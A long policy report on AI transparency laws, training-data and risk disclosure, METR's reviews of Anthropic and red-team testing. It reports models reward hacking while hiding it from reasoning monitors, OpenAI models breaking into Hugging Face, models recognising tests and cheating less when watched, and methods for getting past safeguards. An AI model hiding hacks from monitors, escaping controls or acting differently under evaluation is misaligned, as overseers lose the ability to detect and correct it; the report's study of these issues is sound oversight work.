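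Most of those who share AI models are not large companies, and few mention the AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million Hugging Face "cards", the pages that describe a model, dataset or application, for projects created up to 2 September 2026. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.03%, mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,129 said something about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or two stating that the project complied or that users were responsible for their own compliance, and few explained how.

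Many of these projects fall outside the Act, and a developer can publish everything the Act requires without mentioning it by name, so the 0.03% is not a compliance rate. But some developers have clearly misunderstood the rules. One claimed an exemption because training had used less computing power than a threshold "in the Act", but that threshold appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

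### Whether anyone can check a disclosure

Transparency campaigners often call for "nutrition labels" for AI. Shen and colleagues examined how the United States enforces its food-labelling rules and found few practices worth copying. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture share enforcement under half a dozen statutes. In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies nonetheless abandoned random testing. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Federal law allows competitors, but not consumers, to sue. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, won the right to sue Coca-Cola over a drink with a misleading name while regulators were investigating POM's own health claims.

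California has fewer tools to enforce training-data disclosure than the FDA has to regulate food. AB 2013 would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. To sue under that law, a private claimant must have lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, which is much harder to show than a loss from the use of her work. Even if she wins, the court can only order the developer to comply or to pay back what it took from her. A frank summary of the training data, however, could give a copyright or privacy claimant evidence for a far more expensive lawsuit. A developer concerned only with its legal costs will therefore disclose as little as possible. California's Justice Department has, however, asked for money to monitor the law, according to Popular AI.

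Even a well-funded agency would struggle to check a training-data summary against the finished model, because no reliable test shows whether a model trained on a particular novel. A model may be unable to recite a novel it trained on, and reciting a passage doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed, word for word, passages that were absent from their training data. The models had pieced them together from fragments of other texts.

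An investigator can also compare how well the model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text that cannot have been in its training data. A fair comparison is hard to find because a model can also learn parts of a popular novel from reviews, quotations and study guides.

Authors can prepare a cleaner test before publishing by planting a "canary", a distinctive string that occurs nowhere else. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to hide on her website and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model later predicts the published string better than all the others, either it learned from a copy of her site or the result is a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. The test requires the model's probabilities, which developers do not always release, and it doesn't work for books already published. Developers may also remove random strings when they clean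 their data.

Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that its disclosure is accurate. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and then prove that every step of training used only that data. Shen and colleagues want more research on this but note that fingerprints match only exact copies, so changing a comma in a text changes its fingerprint. Some facts also leave no trace in a model, such as what the company paid the people who labelled the data or whether anyone consented to the data's use. To learn these, a regulator would have to wait for a worker or supplier to complain.

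Lawsuits can open up the training data itself, but they don't end disputes over disclosure. A court has let authors inspect OpenAI's training data, but a search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases. In another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A summary on a company's website deserves less trust than a list produced in court, and the judge found even that list hard to believe.

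Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility, enough staff and penalties in proportion to the violation. They also want lawmakers to stop requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, unless lawmakers also create a way to verify them. The EU, with its single AI Office and large fines, comes closer to this than California. But the office does not check whether a provider used any particular work, so a false answer on a completed form could go undetected for a long time.

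### Whether anyone acts on the information

Training-data disclosure could fail even if the summaries were detailed and true. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure rules usually fail because most people do not read disclosures and cannot use what they read. In a standard example, American home-loan borrowers may face some 50 forms, but Shen and colleagues note that the forms have not curbed predatory lending.

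Readers who object to what a training summary discloses may also have no alternative model to switch to. Most leading developers train on as much of the web as they can get, so a customer who objects to unlicensed books might find that every good writing model was trained on them. Shen and colleagues therefore doubt that customers will put much pressure on developers.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They studied 18 disclosure policies and concluded that many had failed. They found that when policies succeeded, people used the information to make different decisions, and companies changed what they did in response.

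Food labels have sometimes worked this way, despite the weak policing. Since 2006, American labels have had to state the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), a review of 60 studies from several countries by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues, found that labelling was associated with a 64% cut in the artificial trans fat in products. Consumers' total fat intake fell much less, by about 11%. Lawsuits and local bans probably explain part of the fall in trans fat. Still, manufacturers had good reason to act on a label that many shoppers never read, because it gave a single number that everyone knew should be low, any rival could test the product, and other oils were available.

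There is good evidence that disclosure can work even when customers cannot switch suppliers. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water utilities in Massachusetts after a federal rule made the larger ones mail customers a yearly report on water quality. Customers could not change water companies, yet the larger utilities cut their violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44% relative to smaller ones that did not have to mail the reports. However, these reports showed whether the water had broken a legal limit, and the limits and tests already existed.

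A reader who learns that a model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some scraped and some synthetic, cannot tell whether that is good or bad, because a training summary has no set limit to compare it with. Shen and colleagues propose writing the summaries for journalists, academics and charities, who can turn the details into something the public can use.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped to found, is the longest-running attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. It scores them out of 100, with one point for each fact they disclose about their data, computing power, models and products. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports and some disclosed new facts. By the third edition, in December 2025, it had fallen to 40. The fall partly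 reflects a harder test, because that edition changed some of the questions and added secretive companies such as xAI. But the researchers also found that companies were especially secretive about training data. Public scoring seems to have increased disclosure only temporarily. Shen and colleagues also object that, although ten of the original index's points concerned data, it is unclear what good each disclosure was supposed to do.

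A few signs suggest that people are acting on the European rules. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four providers with labelled summaries to discuss their scores. By the time they wrote, only the Apertus team had replied. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the owner of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, had withdrawn them partly in anticipation of the AI Act. That is a change of conduct, although the owner did not say which of the Act's requirements prompted it.

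The EU form also requires providers to name the crawlers that collect pages for them. A website owner can use these names to block the crawlers without help from a regulator or a rival product. If a crawler complies with the block, the owner's new pages stay out of the next model, but the provider has already trained the current model on the old ones.

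## Reporting how models are trained and what risks developers find

Even a complete list of training data is little help in predicting how a model will behave. Two developers could start from the same text and produce one model that reports when it cannot finish a task and another that fakes the result. The difference would come from the later stage of training, when the developer decides what to reward, which answers human raters should prefer and what its staff should watch for. Companies often describe this stage in a few words. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" (training by reward) that use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. A reader can't tell from this what the model was rewarded for, or whether anything went wrong.

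### A misplaced penalty at Google

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model scan it, to spot problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut like tampering with tests. This monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's longer safety report. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the solutions showed 26% more signs of hacking, so counting those words alone would have wrongly suggested that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the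 model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change seen in the other run. Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

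No law in force clearly required Google to report any of this. The rules on training data are irrelevant because the data was not the problem. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a small experimental run would normally fall far below that. New York's similar law did not yet apply.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its signatories, including Google, must give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, describing how the model was trained and anything relevant to how well its safeguards work. The Code gives the example of a model whose reasoning has become harder for humans to read. If the error had affected Gemini 4 Argon itself, Google would probably have had to tell the AI Office, though not the public. A less open company could lawfully have kept the finding private, but Google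 published it, so other developers can now avoid the same mistake.

### What developers must report

Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. The safety chapter of the EU Code applies to providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Meta refused to sign the Code, but it must still meet the Act's requirements.

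| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties, which the Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public, with a yearly review | Public, with a yearly review | Sent to the AI Office, with a yearly review; a public summary only where it helps to assess or reduce risk |
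| Report on each new model | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Sent to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |
| Internal use of models | Summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Similar summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Part of the framework and the model report |
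| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the gravest risks | No rules of its own; general labour law applies | The Code encourages protection; EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
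| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to Brookings, California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover national and international standards, independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. But the developer decides which dangers are serious enough to stop a release. The law also requires the developer to follow its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. The developer can change the framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

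California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new model, which turns the system card from a custom into a legal duty. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, but they do not have to describe the rewards or human feedback that shaped the model. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, although it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A vague system card is unlikely to break that rule.

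A developer may also use its most capable model internally for months before release. Staff may give the model access to valuable code and let it help build its successor, so a rule that applies only at release would miss much of the risk. SB 53 covers this period by requiring developers to send regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A developer may propose a different reasonable schedule, and the summaries are not public.

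#### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from one of the rare catastrophes that the law targets also counts. The only other qualifying incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

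The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not have triggered this duty, since nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI would have had to report it if the models had deceived the company to escape its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they did, whether the test exempted them and how much the episode showed about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

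The EU Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if nobody is hurt, and requires a first report within five days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In principle, the AI Office should therefore hear of an event like the Hugging Face break-in before California officials do. But the duty may not cover a model that exists only in a laboratory, because the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

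#### Who can safely speak up

Staff may know about a danger long before the company reports it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

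An engineer who maintains the servers a company uses to test its models might notice that a model could reach the internet. If her job has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 may not protect her for reporting this. The state's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, but poor security is often legal. She might be safer in New York. The state's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but its labour law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

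California's SB 53 also requires large developers to give the staff it covers an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for such reports.

### Whether companies comply

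Before these laws, developers often published their reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model, and anyone can check whether a company has met that deadline. OpenAI's argument could still work for a model outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

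Checking whether a company follows its framework is harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An outsider could raise the issue because OpenAI had published both the framework and its rating of the model, but settling the dispute would take someone with the authority to interpret the framework.

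Even a report that appears on time and follows the framework may reach the wrong conclusion. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These are long documents in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger in some respect, and METR's verdicts have varied:

- In March 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work.
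- In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that, in METR's view, provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.
- In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

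An ordinary reader could not have reached all of these verdicts from the published reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of company risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all about Anthropic. Anthropic has therefore drawn the public criticism because it invites scrutiny, and readers have far less basis for judging the risk reports of companies that do not.

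Enforcement is only beginning. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September while monitoring other AI companies' compliance with state law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

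No court has tested those allegations yet. California could sue companies for misleading the public long before SB 53, so a win for the state would show the new law's value only if the judgment relied on one of the law's duties or on evidence the law had forced OpenAI to produce. A consumer-protection suit would also come after the event, while SB 53 is supposed to alert officials earlier.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

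METR's longest assessment of Anthropic shows how much a public report can leave out even when a company cooperates. It covered how fast AI is accelerating AI research. If models do more of the work of building new models, new dangers could appear faster than companies and regulators can test for them. Outsiders can observe only the models a company releases, and by the time of a release, its staff may have been using a better model for months.

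The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

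Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and it was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

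METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was cautious about employees' own impressions. In informal polls, employees said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can learn little about why METR settled on "about twice". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

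Anthropic's reason is plausible. A document explaining which methods sped up research would help competitors, and if faster progress is itself dangerous, publishing those methods could increase the danger. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence of this kind, and the company deciding what to withhold benefits from looking safe. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

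METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In August, the public report stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it gave readers a false impression of how far the company was from that threshold. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

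On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have prompted the change, but newer internal results or the duty to be candid with investors could also explain it.

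### Public reports or confidential ones

Publication lets people outside government find mistakes. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's model with the company's framework without a subpoena, and any developer can use Google's finding about written reasoning. But, as with training data, companies tend to keep anything that could hurt them out of public documents. Publishing some details, such as an unfixed way around a model's safeguards, would help criminals.

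A company has less to fear from giving those details to a regulator. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. It also lets a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if it describes what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keeps a complete copy for five years. But as with official inspections of training data, outsiders have to trust that someone acts on the reports.

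Aviation offers some evidence that confidential reporting can reveal problems. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses and mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. People have filed more than two million reports, many about events that no inspector would have seen. California similarly separates the office that receives reports from the attorney general, who can sue, but SB 53 offers no comparable protection to a company that reports its own violation.

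The comparison with NASA holds only in part, because a frontier developer would be much easier to recognise than one pilot among hundreds of thousands. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, with the companies' identities removed. With so few developers, it may have to make those summaries very vague.

A regulator could also read the full report and the public one side by side, as METR did. It could then announce that "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading without publishing Anthropic's methods. The EU is closer to this than California, because signatories of the Code must give the AI Office their complete frameworks and model reports, while California's disaster agency receives only summaries of internal risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena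 METR's full assessment and whatever else Anthropic knows. A subpoena would give elected officials the evidence, but it would be a single request, made after an outside group had already found the problem.

Reading reports this closely takes skilled people. METR needed roughly 28 person-weeks to study one question at one cooperative company. At that rate, an agency examining four kinds of risk at each of five developers once a year would need about a dozen full-time specialists. Ziosi argues that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

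## What red-team testing is and what a result can prove

METR judged Anthropic's models mostly by reading the company's evidence and interviewing its staff, whereas red-team testers attack the model itself. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) object in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this definition leaves open who should do the testing, what resources they need and what should happen to their findings.

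Red teaming began in war games. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for staff who played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the US, and computer-security specialists later borrowed the term. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few AI specialists knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

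### How it differs from other tests

A red-team tester reads the model's last answer and plans the next attempt accordingly, as a real attacker would. Company reports often mention red-teaming alongside four other methods, which would examine different things in a model that is good at writing code:

| Method | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Performance on a fixed set of questions | How many of 500 programming problems the model solves |
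| Capability evaluation | The most the model can do, often with its safeguards off | Whether it can break into a practice network |
| Red-team testing | Whether someone who is trying can make it behave harmfully | Whether a tester posing as a criminal can get its help with a break-in |
| Penetration test | Whether intruders can get into a computer system | Whether hired hackers can steal the model's weights |
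| Audit of controls | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Whether staff ran the tests that the safety framework requires |

Capability evaluations and red-team tests complement each other. A model that is bad at hacking is little use to a criminal even if it agrees to every request, while the safety of a capable model depends on its safeguards. Red-team exercises are harder to combine with audits. Security researchers cited by Feffer and colleagues warn that people may share less about possible weaknesses if they mistake a red-team exercise for an audit.

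### The steps of an exercise

Suppose a developer has built an assistant that reads a user's email and pays bills, and wants to know whether a fraudster could get it to pay a fake invoice. The test's organisers first write down who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach (here, only the user's inbox), what counts as harm and how much of it they would tolerate. Many exercises have been vaguer. Feffer and colleagues examined six, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and found that broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever subject produced harmful answers most easily, although organisers had hoped that a loose brief would encourage variety.

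The organisers then choose the testers and decide what access to give them. Members of the public in the six exercises had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for each task and could only prompt the model. Two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release, and experts were sometimes given models without their safeguards. Feffer and colleagues worry that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a launch, while outsiders who might do so usually lack the power to block it.

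Testers write their attempts by hand or have another model produce them in bulk. They record the model's version and settings for each attempt so that others can repeat it. They should also attack the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems. For the payment assistant, the complete system includes the inbox, the payment software and any step where the user must approve a bill.

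Someone must then decide which attempts succeeded. That is easy if the only question is whether money left the account, but much harder for hate speech, which people define differently. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with contested harms such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information.

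The developer can respond to a failure by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting what the assistant can do, for example by requiring it to ask the user before paying a new supplier. The testers then repeat the successful attacks and try new ones, since a fix may block only the exact prompts they reported. They also send ordinary invoices to check that the assistant still pays them, because an assistant that refused all payments would pass the security test. In the six exercises, developers disclosed so little about their fixes that Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the problems had gone away.

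### What a clean result shows

A tester who finds a repeatable failure has proved that the failure is possible. Finding no failures proves less, and how much less depends partly on the number of attempts.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

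*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If testers send a model 1,000 requests, drawn at random from the kind that customers send, and every answer is harmless, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the rate were higher, the chance of getting 1,000 harmless answers would be less than 5%. The true rate could be zero, but at 0.3%, a model used 10 million times a day would fail about 30,000 times daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

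The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one request are not independent, because they mostly test that one request. An attacker breaks the second assumption by searching for failures instead of sending typical requests. If one prompt in 10 million gets past the safeguards, a thousand random trials have about a 0.01% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker who finds one by searching can reuse it and post it online. For anyone who uses it, the failure rate could be close to 100%, so the testers' 0.3% would not apply.

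Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof in May 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. It shows that a successful attack always exists, but does not show how to find one. Vassilev recommends continuing to red-team, updating the guardrails as new attacks appear and preparing to recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a successful attack take more resources than attackers have.

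A red-team result is therefore more useful as a measure of how much effort a model withstood than as a failure rate. Safes are rated in a similar way. A TL-30 rating means that a safe's door withstood expert attack with specified tools for 30 minutes, not that the safe is impossible to open. A comparable statement about a model would be "Two experts with full access found nothing in six weeks", although a cleverer method might still find a flaw in an afternoon.

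The result also applies only to the version that the testers attacked. Developers keep changing a model's weights, instructions, filters and tools, and a chatbot that was safe when it could only produce text may not be safe once it can make payments. Even one set of weights can come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, the second of which gives vetted users more freedom in biology and cybersecurity. A test that found no way past Fable's safeguards would be weak evidence about those of Mythos. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether one exists.

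### One try or many

Developers usually report how often a model succeeds on a single try, which can hide unreliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

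The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

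If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. A red team therefore needs to vary its prompts to find the versions that fail, and repeat each one to catch intermittent failures.

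An attacker can also repeat a request. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one answer.

The scores do not carry over to safety tests, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the exam did not test safeguards. People who tried the original question in each family also made mistakes, and were right 91% of the time. Still, in any subject, a model that is right 97% of the time on single tries can fail often over many tries.

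### Whether testers saw the model's full ability

Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities by using it badly. Researchers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and it matters most when the ability is dangerous. A team may conclude that a model cannot help build a weapon only because the team wrote poor prompts or gave the model too little time.

A single setting can greatly change a model's test score. Most leading models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. On the stricter measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at the maximum, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both. A tester who used only the low setting to save money would have badly underrated Sonnet but hardly underrated Neon, and could not have known this without trying both settings. The models also lacked a search engine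 and the ability to run code, which an attacker's model might have.

Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a fixed set of questions chosen because it worked well on one model revealed less of the ability being measured in some other models. Choosing the questions separately for each model gave better results.

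A capability score is a minimum, because an attacker with more time, better tools or a luckier prompt may get more out of the model than the testers did. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would have to recognise that it was being tested.

### Whether models recognise a test

Li and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, though newer models have since been released.

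A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. In the online post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes putting Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

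*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspecting a test may not have caused the difference, since the episodes that look most like tests may also be those where the danger is most obvious. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but then poured a liquid as instructed.

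Experiments that manipulate models' reasoning directly have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that researchers in 2025 changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing thoughts about being tested. A 2026 experiment on openly available models found small effects at most.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during automated safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures. In 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, this activity linked recognition of the test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer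 or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results. Li and colleagues point out that a model could also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that nothing there is real.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. The paper also describes a partial remedy, which is to alter a model's internal activity so that it acts more as it would with real users. Outside testers can rarely do this with commercial models because it requires access to the weights.

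### The search for shared standards

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that give the appearance of safety but provide little of it. They found no agreement on what an exercise should cover, who should take part, how to judge success or what to publish. Only three of the six exercises they examined led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. A company could say it had red-teamed its model whether it spent an afternoon or six months on testing.

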